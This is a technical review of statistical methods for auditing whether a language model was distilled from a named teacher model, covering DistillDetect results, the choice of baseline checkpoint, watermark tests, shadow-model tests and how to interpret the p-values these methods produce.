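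The candidates were the three teachers and Gemma-3-27B-IT, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Students trained on OpenMathInstruct prompts were probed with s1 prompts, and vice versa. The teachers' answers were cut to 2,048 tokens for both training and testing so that differences in length would not make the task too easy. The table shows the percentage of students whose teacher each method identified.

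| Method | Llama-3.3-70B (7 students) | Qwen-3-8B (6 students) | GPT-OSS-120B (6 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 28.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Likelihood adjusted for compressibility | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shared word sequences | 100.0 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| Embedding similarity | 100.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Likelihood of the student's text under each teacher | 100.0 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| Reference-normalised score | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

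The reference-normalised score identified every teacher. The true teacher also won at least 99.9 percent of the sorted comparisons in each group, so the sorted rule alone would have been right for all 19 students.

Raw likelihood identified only two of the 19 teachers, well below the rate expected from guessing, which implies a consistent bias towards the wrong candidates. The perfect scores for Llama in the next four rows are weak evidence that those methods work, because a method that named Llama for every student would also score 100 percent in that column. The results for likelihood adjusted for compressibility are exactly what such a method would produce.

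Subtracting the checkpoint's score for each teacher from the student's worked less well with text similarity than with likelihood. When similarity was measured by shared word sequences, accuracy rose to 66.7 percent for Qwen-3-8B but only reached 16.7 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. DistillDetect's success therefore seems to depend on combining likelihood with the checkpoint. One possible reason is that a likelihood score uses every token of a long answer, and so includes changes in probability too small to alter what the student writes.

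Excluding the five students that did not improve could have made the test easier, but probably not by much. Some of them were copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct taught by GPT-OSS-120B, and the method identified the teacher when Rawat and colleagues used the same pairing in another experiment.

They also measured how quickly the signal appears by testing a Qwen-2.5-1.5B student after every 16 training examples. From the 32nd example until the end of training, the method ranked the true teacher first for all three teachers. The student had received only two updates after 32 examples, and the first changed nothing because its learning rate was so close to zero, so one small update was effectively enough to identify the teacher.

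The test could be this sensitive because the checkpoint differed from the student only by that update. In a released model, months of other training may separate the two. The experiment also shows that we can infer little from a correct identification about how much of the teacher's text the student saw, or whether the student benefited from it.

### Published students of DeepSeek-R1

Rawat and colleagues then tested seven published models with a documented teacher, DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek had distilled six of them, and the seventh, s1.1-32B, came from the group behind the s1 prompts. They tested ten candidate teachers, using the base model each student had started from as the earlier checkpoint. The method identified R1 as the teacher of all seven students with both sets of probe prompts. On the OpenMathInstruct prompts, R1 won an average of 97.2 percent of the sorted comparisons, which is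 high enough that the sorted rule must have been right for every student.

This is a more realistic test, since Rawat and colleagues did not control the training prompts, the filtering or the fine-tuning settings. But all seven students had the same teacher, and six came from the same developer, so the seven results are far from independent. Jang and colleagues point out that the training data for s1.1-32B contained every s1 probe prompt, each paired with an answer from R1. For that student, only the OpenMathInstruct result tests whether the signal extends to new questions.

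For the largest student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the checkpoint was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which was also one of the ten candidate teachers. A model tends to predict its own text very well, so the student had little room to predict that candidate's answers better than the checkpoint did. An auditor who suspects that a student's earlier checkpoint was also its teacher can't use that checkpoint as the baseline.

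Jang and colleagues reran DistillDetect on twelve models that other developers had made from two of the R1 students. Ten had undergone reinforcement learning or self-play without more text from R1, and two had been trained on further R1 answers. With the original base model as the checkpoint, the method identified R1 as the teacher for all twelve on both sets of mathematics prompts, and the mean rule alone gave the same result. This suggests that the signal can survive later training, at least when that training does not introduce another teacher.

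The number of prompts needed depended on the dataset. Jang and colleagues repeatedly drew random sets from the 200 available prompts and counted how often the mean rule was right for all twelve models. It succeeded in 96 percent of draws with five OpenMathInstruct prompts, but in only 65 percent with five s1 prompts. Reaching 98 percent with s1 took 100 prompts.

A harder test added close relatives of R1 to the candidates. For each of the seven students that Rawat and colleagues had studied, the pool now included the other six, making sixteen candidates. DistillDetect still identified R1 as the teacher for six of the seven students, while each method that compared only the models' current outputs identified it for just one. DistillDetect probably did better because many of these relatives share a base model with the student, so the student's earlier checkpoint already predicts some of the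 patterns in their outputs, and the subtraction discounts those patterns.

The method is less reliable when the student has had two teachers. Jang and colleagues took 18 students that had learned from one teacher and trained each again on 1,000 answers from another. For the comparison, they used the checkpoint from before both rounds of training. DistillDetect identified the second teacher for 11 of the 18 students after a tenth of the new training, and for 14 by the end.

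The student did learn from the later teacher, so naming it is not exactly a mistake, but an auditor who suspected the earlier teacher would find little support for that suspicion. Rawat and colleagues restrict their claims to students with a single teacher and no later training stages. They also leave open what would happen if one model wrote the answers and another paraphrased them before training.

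### Choosing the checkpoint

The ideal checkpoint is the student immediately before distillation, which we can call *S*<sub>0</sub>. If the auditor uses a different model *R*, the score for any text becomes

$$\ell_R-\ell_S = (\ell_R-\ell_{S_0}) + (\ell_{S_0}-\ell_S)$$

The last bracket is the score the auditor wants. The first bracket is the difference between the chosen checkpoint and the ideal one, which can be large enough to change the ranking.

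To see how much this matters, Rawat and colleagues distilled copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and tried four checkpoints. The figures show the percentage of students whose teacher the method identified.

| Checkpoint | Llama-3.3-70B as teacher | GPT-OSS-120B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (*S*<sub>0</sub>) | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 | 100 |
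| Llama-3.2-3B (base model) | 100 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | 100 | 0 |

Identification of GPT-OSS-120B fell from 100 percent to zero with either base model as the checkpoint. The experiment had one base student and two sets of training prompts, so each figure probably comes from only one or two students. The direction of the effect is still clear, because the true teacher won 1.5 percent of sorted comparisons with one base model and 17.5 percent with the other.

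One possible explanation follows from the formula. Suppose instruction training had already reduced the student's loss on Llama's text by 0.30 and on GPT-OSS's by 0.05, and distillation from GPT-OSS then reduced them by a further 0.05 and 0.20. GPT-OSS scores higher when the reduction is measured from *S*<sub>0</sub> (0.20 to 0.05), but Llama scores higher when it is measured from the base model (0.35 to 0.25), because that score also includes everything the student learned from Meta's instruction training. If this is what happened, the base models' perfect results for Llama may partly reflect the same bias.

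The success of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is more encouraging. It is from an earlier generation and is more than twice the student's size, but it has had similar instruction training. An auditor may therefore not need the student's exact predecessor. A closely related model can work if it has had the same kinds of training, apart from the suspected distillation.

If the checkpoint was saved after the distillation, the subtraction removes the evidence. Jang and colleagues found that DistillDetect then identified R1 as the teacher for only three of their twelve models. When no suitable checkpoint exists, an auditor with the student's weights might try to make one. Watson and colleagues did something similar for membership inference, training the target model on other data until it partly forgot its original examples. This gave an AUC of 0.708 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.731 using a separately trained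 model. It is not known whether a student would forget a teacher's way of writing as readily as an image model forgets individual images.

### Probe prompts and prompt templates

The auditor doesn't need to use the same questions the developer used to train the student. Rawat and colleagues tested probe prompts from the student's own training set, from the other mathematics set, and from programming tasks. The method identified the teachers of all 19 students with each set of prompts, and the true teacher's share of sorted comparisons fell only to 98.8 percent on the programming tasks.

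They also tried the opposite mismatch, using mathematics prompts to test X-Coder, a published programming model that learned from several reasoning models, including R1. They report that a teacher-specific signal remained. But programming and mathematics both require step-by-step solutions, and Jang and colleagues found that DistillDetect failed on conversational prompts for most of their R1 descendants.

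A customised prompt template can cause more trouble than a change of subject, because it can alter the format of the teacher's answers. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct normally puts its solutions under numbered step headings, as it did in all 200 OpenMathInstruct answers that Rawat and colleagues examined. They collected 918 answers using an existing template that substantially changes this style, and trained four students on them. The auditor, who doesn't know about the template, collects Llama's answers in their usual style and tests the students for habits they had no chance to learn.

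Accuracy fell from 100 to 50 percent. To reduce the mismatch, Rawat and colleagues showed each candidate teacher a few of the student's own questions and answers before asking it the probe question. The candidates could then imitate the student's format, so their answers differed less in style from the text the student had trained on. Accuracy rose to 75 percent, and the test failed only on the Gemma-based student.

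That improvement is only one more correct identification among four students. The true teacher's average share of sorted comparisons rose only from 65.9 to 67.1 percent. The accuracy figures also come from the better of the two ranking rules, which matters more here than in the main experiment because the scores are much closer. Examples from the student may help when the template is unknown, but this experiment is too small to show how often. They could also make identification harder by making all the candidates write alike.

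### When the teacher's reasoning is hidden

When the auditor had R1's reasoning traces, the method identified R1 as the teacher of all seven published students. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, accuracy fell to zero, and R1 won 0.5 percent of sorted comparisons. Random guessing among ten candidates would have picked R1 10 percent of the time, so removing the traces must have done more than weaken the signal.

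The likely explanation is that these students had learned to begin every response with a long stretch of reasoning. The earlier checkpoint had not learned this, so the student assigns a lower probability than the checkpoint does to an answer that starts immediately. R1's score would then be low or even negative because the student had learned from R1. The paper's description of the test suggests that other candidates' answers still included their reasoning, which may have given them an advantage.

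The controlled experiments by Rawat and colleagues suggest that reliable identification depends on the auditor collecting the same kind of text that the student learned from. This differs slightly from their own conclusion, which is that access to reasoning traces is critical. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct produces no separate trace, yet the method identified it as the teacher of all seven of its students. If a developer obtained full traces and the auditor can see only answers, the test may fail badly. If both could obtain only summaries, the test might still work, but they do not report how well the main score identifies a teacher in that case.

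For OpenAI's o1 and o3, which hide their original reasoning, Rawat and colleagues propose an additional check based on unusual characters. These models use many symbols outside ASCII, the basic set of 128 letters, digits and punctuation marks. The auditor prepares two versions of each o1 answer, one with the original symbols and one that replaces every symbol with a code, so that a bullet point becomes `\u2022`. The check is the difference between their average reference-normalised scores:

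$$\Delta = \bar f_{\text{original}} - \bar f_{\text{coded}}$$

A student that has learned o1's use of symbols should have gained more on the original version, so Δ should be positive. Rawat and colleagues trained four students on o1's answers and OpenAI's summaries of o1's reasoning. For these students, Δ ranged from 0.057 to 0.073 on 100 new mathematics questions. For nine Llama and Gemma models that they did not expect to have learned from o1 or o3, Δ ranged from −0.073 to 0.037.

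The two groups do not overlap, but the comparison was uneven. Each student was measured against the same model just before distillation, while each of the nine controls was measured against a model from an earlier generation. One control differed from its checkpoint by as much as any student did, though in the opposite direction, so ordinary changes between generations can produce gaps of this size. None of the controls was a student of another teacher that uses many unusual symbols, so a positive result can't distinguish o1 from such a teacher. Rawat and colleagues treat the check as a cue to use alongside other evidence.

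## How improbable is the shared behaviour?

To support an accusation, an auditor needs to know how often a student that never trained on the named teacher would agree with that teacher as closely as the suspect does. The suspect's agreement is weak evidence if one such student in ten would match it, but needs an explanation if only one in ten thousand would.

### The probability an accusation needs

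Let *A*(*S*, *T*) be any measure of agreement between a student and a teacher, and let *a* be the value the auditor observed. The required probability is

$$p = \Pr_{S' \sim H_0}\big[A(S',T) \ge a\big]$$

where *S′* is a student drawn at random from those that fit the null hypothesis, *H*<sub>0</sub>. This is a p-value, and the probability is over students, not over questions put to one student.

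The null hypothesis needs a precise definition. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives one for the related problem of proving that a model trained on a particular text. In its setup, a developer collects a training set containing the disputed text, then tosses a coin to decide whether to remove it. Under the null hypothesis, the developer removed the text before training the model. For distillation, the equivalent comparison is with the models that the same developer would have made from the same base model and the same data without the teacher's answers.

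Chen and Du use a looser null hypothesis, that the suspect was trained independently of the teacher. The result can then depend on which independent models are chosen for comparison. If the comparison group is full of old or weak models, which may resemble no modern teacher, almost any capable suspect will look suspiciously close to the teacher.

### Innocent sources of agreement

A student can agree with a teacher for innocent reasons besides shared public text and questions with only one correct answer. The two models may descend from the same base model. Chat assistants also share a style, with headings, bulleted lists and a helpful tone, which developers may have arrived at separately. And the student's training data may include some of the teacher's writing from the web.

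*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models only on questions that both got wrong, so that shared correct answers don't count as agreement. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

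Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where they knew it, architecture. This complicates distillation tests because suspected students are usually strong models. Their agreement with a strong teacher should be compared with other strong models' agreement with that teacher.

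Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this kind of correlation matters. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then the probability that both accept the same false claim is

$$\Pr(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

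If two models misjudge 10 and 5 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.5 percent of those claims. Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts of 15 models with public weights from the models' internal activations, and found an average correlation of 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 within a family. With a correlation of 0.26, the two models in this example would both be wrong on 2.2 percent of false claims, more than four times the rate an auditor would expect by assuming independence.

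Another problem is that teacher text on the web makes the null hypothesis less clear. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it trained R1's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the company's researchers told referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. Both statements could be true, and R1 could still show traces of OpenAI's style.

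If a model trained on a web crawl that included some of the teacher's output, the null hypothesis of no exposure is false. But rejecting it wouldn't show that the developer harvested the teacher's output. For an accusation of harvesting, the fairer null hypothesis is that the student saw no more of the teacher's text than any large web crawl would contain.

Even removing every copy of the teacher's text might not be enough. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model trained without the Harry Potter books. It would still predict the original text better than a version with the hero renamed Leo Osborne, because the web is full of reviews, encyclopedia pages and fan writing about them. A popular assistant's phrases can spread in the same way, through people and models that imitate it.

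### Rare agreements carry more evidence

The evidential value of an observation *E* depends on how much more often it occurs with distillation than without it. The likelihood ratio measures this:

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{distilled})}{P(E \mid \text{not distilled})}$$

Suppose the student and teacher give the same correct answer to an easy problem and make the same strange mistake on a hard one. Reasonable probabilities might be as follows.

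| Observation | If distilled | If not distilled | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same correct answer | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Same strange mistake | 0.20 | 0.005 | 40 |

The shared mistake is much stronger evidence of distillation than a shared correct answer, even though most distilled students would not make it. If the observations were independent, it would take nearly 70 shared correct answers to provide as much evidence as one shared mistake. Not finding the mistake is only slight evidence against distillation, with a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.995, or about 0.8.

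An auditor has to measure how rare a shared behaviour is among undistilled models, because agreements that look unusual can be common. On the four-option questions, a student that copied all its teacher's mistakes would choose the same wrong answer 100 percent of the time. Pairs of models do so 60 percent of the time on average, so each shared mistake has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.7. Assuming random guesses among the three wrong options would give a ratio of 3.

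Auditors can multiply the ratios for separate observations only if those observations are independent under each hypothesis. In Kim and colleagues' data, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave the same wrong answer to all but about four of these. Multiplying 1.7 by itself 3,100 times would give a number with about 700 digits, apparently in favour of distillation. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models. The agreement can't be a coincidence, but one model being a lightly modified copy of the other would explain it at least as well as distillation. The shared mistakes probably have a single cause, and counting them doesn't reveal what it is.

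### Does naming the teacher help?

There is a natural argument that comparing the student with a named teacher suits an accusation better than running a closed-set classifier:

1. An accusation needs the probability that a student never trained on the named teacher would agree with it this closely.
2. A closed-set classifier's probabilities compare the listed systems only with one another, so they can't supply this figure.
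3. A direct comparison with the named teacher gives a measure of agreement that doesn't depend on who else is on the list.
4. A baseline, such as an earlier checkpoint, shows how much agreement to expect without distillation.

The conclusion would be that a named-teacher comparison with a baseline supplies the missing probability.

A classifier can give a confident answer even when the true source is missing, as the earlier example showed. To account for this, an auditor could run the classifier on several hundred students known never to have trained on the named teacher, and count how many score at least as high for that teacher as the suspect did. The resulting p-value would be valid for students of that kind. The classifier's limitation therefore comes from lacking a comparison group, and any other score without one would have the same limitation.

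A single reference-normalised score doesn't depend on which other teachers are on the list of candidate teachers, because it uses only the student, its earlier checkpoint and one teacher's text. DistillDetect's final verdict, however, depends on how far the leading teacher is ahead of the runner-up, so removing the runner-up from the list can turn a negative result into a positive one.

The premise about the baseline is the weakest. An earlier checkpoint provides a starting point for one student, but it doesn't show how much undistilled students vary. Suppose a student's normalised score for the named teacher is 0.25. If similar students trained without that teacher usually score around 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.03, a score of 0.25 is extremely unlikely. If they usually score around 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.10, about one in six would score at least 0.25. The student,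 checkpoint and score are the same in both cases, so the auditor can't tell from them which case applies.

Collecting more text from the same student doesn't solve this. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that, even when it hasn't trained on a certain text, has a 50% chance of a zero loss on that text because of randomness in training. Its loss on every other unseen text is 1. A test that treats a loss below 0.5 as proof of training will wrongly flag half of the models that didn't train on that text. But an auditor who has only one model and checks the test on other unseen texts will find no errors.

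Chen and Du make a related criticism, that existing distillation tests report a score or a ranking without a bounded false-positive rate for a particular teacher and suspect. Naming the teacher therefore helps the auditor decide what to test, but working out how improbable the shared behaviour is needs a group of undistilled students or some other source of known randomness.

### When an exact probability is possible

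Known randomness is available when someone has deliberately added it to the teacher's text. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article. The publisher later ranks the true identifier among all those that could have been chosen, by the probability a model assigns to each. If the model was not trained on the article or anything derived from it, the true identifier is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that it is among the top *k* of *n* possibilities is then at most *k*/*n*, however the developer trained the model.

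Watermarks work on the same principle. In Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, the provider draws a secret key at random, and the key subtly influences the teacher's choice of words. The auditor draws *M* decoy keys in the same way, generates teacher text under each of them, and measures how closely the student's text aligns with each key. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{decoys that score at least as high as the real key}\}}{M+1}$$

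For a student that never learned from the watermarked text, the real key is another random draw, so this p-value is exact. With *M* decoys, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*M* + 1), so an auditor needs at least 999 decoys to reach 0.001. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the method detected 79 percent of distilled students when the watermark used its shortest context window and 45 percent when it used its longest.

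According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026. A positive test for the watermark would show that a student had learned from that text.

Tests of weight ancestry can create their own comparison group. One test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) rearranges a model's weights in 99 ways that leave its output unchanged, then ranks the original among the copies. This procedure can't give a meaningful p-value for similarity of output, because all the copies produce the same output. There is also no equivalent of the decoy keys for an ordinary teacher's style, because nobody drew that style at random from a set of equally likely ones.

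### What a p-value of 10<sup>−121</sup> means

Rawat and colleagues report very small p-values for teacher identification. For each probe, they record whether the true teacher has the highest reference-normalised score of the *K* candidates. If it wins *w* of *N* probes, the p-value is

$$p = \sum_{j=w}^{N}\binom{N}{j}\left(\frac{1}{K}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{N-j}$$

The controlled experiments had four candidates and 200 probes per student. If the true teacher wins every probe, only the last term remains, and *p* is (1/4)<sup>200</sup>, or 3.9 × 10<sup>−121</sup>. The reported values for these students range from this minimum to 3.5 × 10<sup>−71</sup>, which corresponds to 170 wins out of 200. For the published students of DeepSeek-R1, with ten candidates, the smallest value is (1/10)<sup>200</sup>, or 10<sup>−200</sup>.

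These figures would be the probability of innocent agreement if, for an undistilled student, every candidate were equally likely to win each probe, independently of the other probes. Real students don't meet these conditions, because training on something else can improve a student's predictions more for one candidate than for the others, as the earlier example of practice on long solutions showed. That candidate might then win nearly every probe.

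In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in tests for training data. They compared two sets of Wikipedia text that a set of models had never trained on, one of which consisted of articles written after 2023. A published membership test still identified the other set as training data, with an AUC of 0.7, apparently because it was responding to differences between periods. When they compared text from the same source and period, the test performed close to chance. Two teachers' answers to the same question can hardly be treated as samples from one source, so a consistent difference between them is not surprising.

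Rawat and colleagues note that with about 200 probes, even a negligible difference between candidates can be statistically significant, including for models that were never distilled. In their check for o1's unusual symbols, three of the nine control models had statistically significant gaps, and the p-value for Gemma-3-12B-IT was 5 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. For this check, they recommend relying on the size of the gap.

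There is a second problem, which would remain even if each candidate were equally likely to be an undistilled student's favourite. The 200 probes all go to the same student, so anything peculiar about that student can affect every one of them. Suppose that a fraction *q* of undistilled students have some lasting tendency to favour the named teacher's text, strong enough for that teacher to win every probe. For all other undistilled students, the winners are random. The probability that an undistilled student gives the teacher a perfect record is then

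$$P(\text{all } N \text{ wins} \mid \text{not distilled}) = q + (1-q)\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{N}$$

If *q* is 1 percent, this probability is about 1.1 percent with five probes and 1.0 percent with 200. Using 2,000 probes would shrink the second term further but leave the total at 1 percent.

An auditor can estimate *q* only by testing more students. If the auditor tests 19 independent undistilled students and finds no false positives, the true rate could still be as high as 15 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take 299 such students with no false positives.

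The test in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* has a similar limitation. It computes its p-value from differences between prompts and treats those differences as independent. Adding prompts can therefore lower the p-value even if no more undistilled models are tested.

### DistillDetect's detection test

The binomial test assumes that the true teacher is already known. To decide whether a student learned from any of the candidates, Rawat and colleagues use a more demanding test based on the margin, which is the difference between the two highest average scores:

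$$\delta = \bar{s}_1 - \bar{s}_2$$

The true teacher should score well ahead of the runner-up if it is on the list, and the candidates should score more evenly if it isn't.

They choose a threshold τ from students whose teachers are known, trying each observed margin as a cutoff and keeping the one with the best F1. They then test whether the suspect's margin exceeds τ by more than the variation between probes would explain. If *s<sub>d</sub>* is the standard deviation of the per-probe differences between the top two candidates, the test statistic is

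$$t = \frac{\delta-\tau}{s_d/\sqrt{N}}$$

When the differences are clearly not normally distributed, they use a rank-based test instead.

The p-value is multiplied by *K* − 1 because the leading teacher was selected as the best of *K* candidates. Distillation is reported only if the corrected p-value is below 0.05 on both sets of probe prompts and both sets point to the same teacher.

For example, suppose the margin is 0.12, the threshold is 0.067, the standard deviation is 0.30 and there are 200 probes. Then *t* is about 2.5 and the uncorrected p-value is about 0.0066. The corrected p-value is 0.020 with four candidates, which passes, and 0.059 with ten, which doesn't.

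This p-value also describes variation between probes from one student. It is low if the student's margin, measured over a very large number of probes, would probably exceed τ. It does not show whether undistilled students can also have margins above τ, which depends entirely on how τ was calibrated.

Rawat and colleagues evaluated the test on the 19 controlled students from their identification experiments. They tested each student on both prompt sets, with and without its true teacher on the list, for a total of 76 cases. They ran two evaluations, one with a threshold set from students built on other base models and one with a threshold set from students of other teachers. The accuracy columns show how often the margin fell on the correct side of the threshold, and the remaining columns show the final verdicts, which require both prompt sets to agree.

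| True teacher | Students detected | Accuracy, unseen student | Accuracy, unseen teacher | False detections, unseen student | False detections, unseen teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6/6 | 24/24 | 15/24 | 0/6 | 4/6 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6/6 | 22/24 | 15/24 | 0/6 | 1/6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1/7 | 17/28 | 16/28 | 0/7 | 0/7 |
| Total | 13/19 | 63/76 | 46/76 | 0/19 | 5/19 |

The test detected every student of the two reasoning models but only one of Llama's seven. For those seven students, the binomial p-values were all 3.5 × 10<sup>−71</sup> or lower. Llama won nearly every probe, but by margins too small to reach the threshold.

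When the threshold came from other teachers' students, accuracy fell from 83 to 61 percent, compared with 50 percent for always giving the same answer. When the true teacher was left off the list of candidates, the test wrongly named another teacher for five of the 19 students. Rawat and colleagues suggest this happens because the size of the scores depends much more on the teacher than on the student. Llama's students have small margins, which lower the threshold enough to let through false matches for students of a reasoning model. They call this explanation suggestive because they had only three teachers.

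The threshold transferred even less well to published models. The best single threshold for the controlled students, 0.067, classified 65 of 76 cases correctly (85.5 percent). The same threshold classified 15 of 28 cases correctly (53.6 percent) for the seven published students of R1, barely better than guessing.

Rawat and colleagues solved most of this by recalibrating the threshold for each published student using the other six, which raised accuracy to 26 of 28. The full test detected six of the seven students and made no false detections when R1 was off the list. It missed s1.1-32B even though R1 ranked first on both prompt sets, because the margin on the OpenMathInstruct prompts was only 0.105. The recalibrated threshold was 0.176, more than two and a half times the original. An auditor can recalibrate this way only if they have other students known to have learned from the named teacher.

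Every student in these evaluations was distilled from some teacher, even when that teacher had been removed from the list of candidates. The cases with the teacher removed are a fair test of whether the method blames a listed teacher for an unlisted teacher's influence, but they don't show how often it would accuse a developer that had distilled from nobody. The 0/19 result is also weaker evidence than 19 independent cases would be, because the students came from only four base models and three teachers.

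### From a positive result to the probability of distillation

Even a known false-positive rate is not the probability that an accused developer is innocent. That also depends on how likely distillation was before the test. If π is this prior probability, *s* is the proportion of distilled students that the test detects, and α is its false-positive rate, then

$$P(\text{distilled} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

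Suppose a test detects every distilled student and has a false-positive rate of 2 percent, the significance level Chen and Du use. Suppose also that 1 percent of the models tested were distilled from the named teacher. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are distilled, and all of them test positive. Of the other 9,900, 2 percent, or 198, also test positive. Only 100 of the 298 positive results are correct, so a model that tests positive has about a 34 percent probability of having been distilled from the teacher.

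The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. A positive result is 50 times more likely with distillation than without it, so it raises the odds of distillation from 1:99 to 50:99. If the test detected only 13 in 19 distilled students, as DistillDetect did in the controlled experiments, the probability of distillation would fall to about 26 percent.

If the auditor had other evidence, such as account records, that already made distillation 50 percent likely, a positive result from the perfect detector would raise the probability to 98 percent. A behavioural test is therefore much more convincing when it supports independent evidence than when it is used to search through models that nobody had reason to suspect.

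A search needs a far lower false-positive rate. With a prior of 1 percent, even a detector that catches every case of distillation would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05 percent to make distillation 95 percent likely after a positive result. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that tests of whether an example was in a model's training data should be judged by how much they detect at false-positive rates of 0.1 percent or below. They found that most earlier methods did poorly by this standard, a weakness that average accuracy had hidden.

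Testing many suspects creates a further problem. If an auditor tests 20 undistilled models and each has an independent 2 percent chance of a false positive, the probability of at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

An auditor who tests 20 students and publishes only the positive result will make it seem much stronger than it is. To keep the chance of any false accusation at about 2 percent, the auditor would have to require a p-value below 0.001 for each student. DistillDetect's correction accounts for the number of candidate teachers in one test, but not for the number of students tested. If an auditor separately tested 20 innocent students against each of ten teachers, with a 2 percent chance of a false positive in each of the 200 tests, at least one false positive would be almost certain.

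## Training comparison models with and without the teacher

An auditor who has no group of undistilled students can train one. In Chen and Du's test, the auditor also trains a second group on the named teacher's text, to see what score to expect with and without distillation from that teacher. The models in both groups are called shadow models. The distilled shadows learn to reproduce the teacher's reasoning, while the independent shadows learn the reference answers to the same questions and never see the teacher's text.

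### From 500 questions to one p-value

In Chen and Du's experiment, the teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and every suspect and shadow started from Llama-3.2-3B. The auditor had 500 questions from CoT-Collection, a dataset for teaching models to reason step by step, and trained 50 shadows of each kind, each on its own random half of the questions. They were all fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

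Each model then processes the teacher's reasoning for all 500 questions, and the auditor records three signals. The first is the average log-probability the model assigns to the teacher's tokens. The second is the average entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model is confident about what comes next. The third is token agreement, the fraction of positions where the model's most probable token matches the teacher's.

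The auditor analyses each signal separately. For question *i*, the 50 distilled shadows give 50 values of the signal, summarised by their mean μ<sub>*D,i*</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>*D,i*</sub>. The independent shadows give μ<sub>*I,i*</sub> and σ<sub>*I,i*</sub>. If *g*(*f*, *i*) is the value for model *f*, and 𝒩 is the normal density, the evidence from one question and the total are

$$\lambda_i(f) = \log\frac{\mathcal{N}\big(g(f,i);\,\mu_{D,i},\sigma_{D,i}^2\big)}{\mathcal{N}\big(g(f,i);\,\mu_{I,i},\sigma_{I,i}^2\big)}, \qquad \Lambda(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{500}\lambda_i(f)$$

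Suppose that on one question the distilled shadows average −0.80 per token and the independent shadows average −0.90, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. A suspect with a value of −0.82 gets λ = 0.3, so its value is about 1.35 times as likely under distillation as under independent training, which is very little evidence. But if the suspect's λ averaged 0.3 over all 500 questions, Λ would be 150, which, taken literally, is a likelihood ratio of e<sup>150</sup>.

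Chen and Du don't take it literally. They also calculate Λ for every independent shadow and rank the suspect's Λ among these values. When they calculate a shadow's Λ, they leave that shadow out of the estimates of its group's means and standard deviations. The p-value follows the same formula as in the watermark test, with *M* independent shadows in place of the decoy keys. If three of the 50 shadows score at least as high as the suspect, *p* is 4/51, or 0.078. If none does, *p* is 1/51, or just under 0.02.

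### Weak evidence per question, clear separation per model

The table compares a verdict based on a single question with one based on the total.

| Signal | AUC, one question | Detected at 5% false positives, one question | AUC, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.672 | 8.6% | 1.000 |
| Entropy | 0.672 | 9.8% | 1.000 |
| Token agreement | 0.635 | 7.3% | 1.000 |

A single question is nearly useless for telling the two groups of shadow models apart, but with all 500 questions the groups didn't overlap on any signal. The test also correctly classified every suspect model as distilled or independent.

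For two normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.672 on one question corresponds to a gap of 0.63 standard deviations between their means. When the auditor adds up the scores from *N* independent questions, the gap grows by a factor of √*N*, so 500 questions would widen it to about 14 standard deviations.

But the questions all go to the same model, so their scores may be correlated. If every pair of questions had a correlation of 0.1, the gap would be only about 2 standard deviations and the AUC about 0.92. The perfect separation therefore suggests that the shadow models differed little in ways that affected all the questions at once. That is plausible for models made from the same base with the same settings, but may not hold for models from different developers.

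Chen and Du also report a false-positive rate of 0.02 with 50 shadows, 0.05 with 20 and 0.20 with five. Each rate is exactly 1/*M*, where *M* is the number of shadows. This would happen if each independent shadow were compared with the highest score among the others, because only the top scorer would exceed that threshold, whatever the scores were. The rates therefore reflect the number of shadows and do not measure how often the test would flag a model that wasn't distilled from the teacher.

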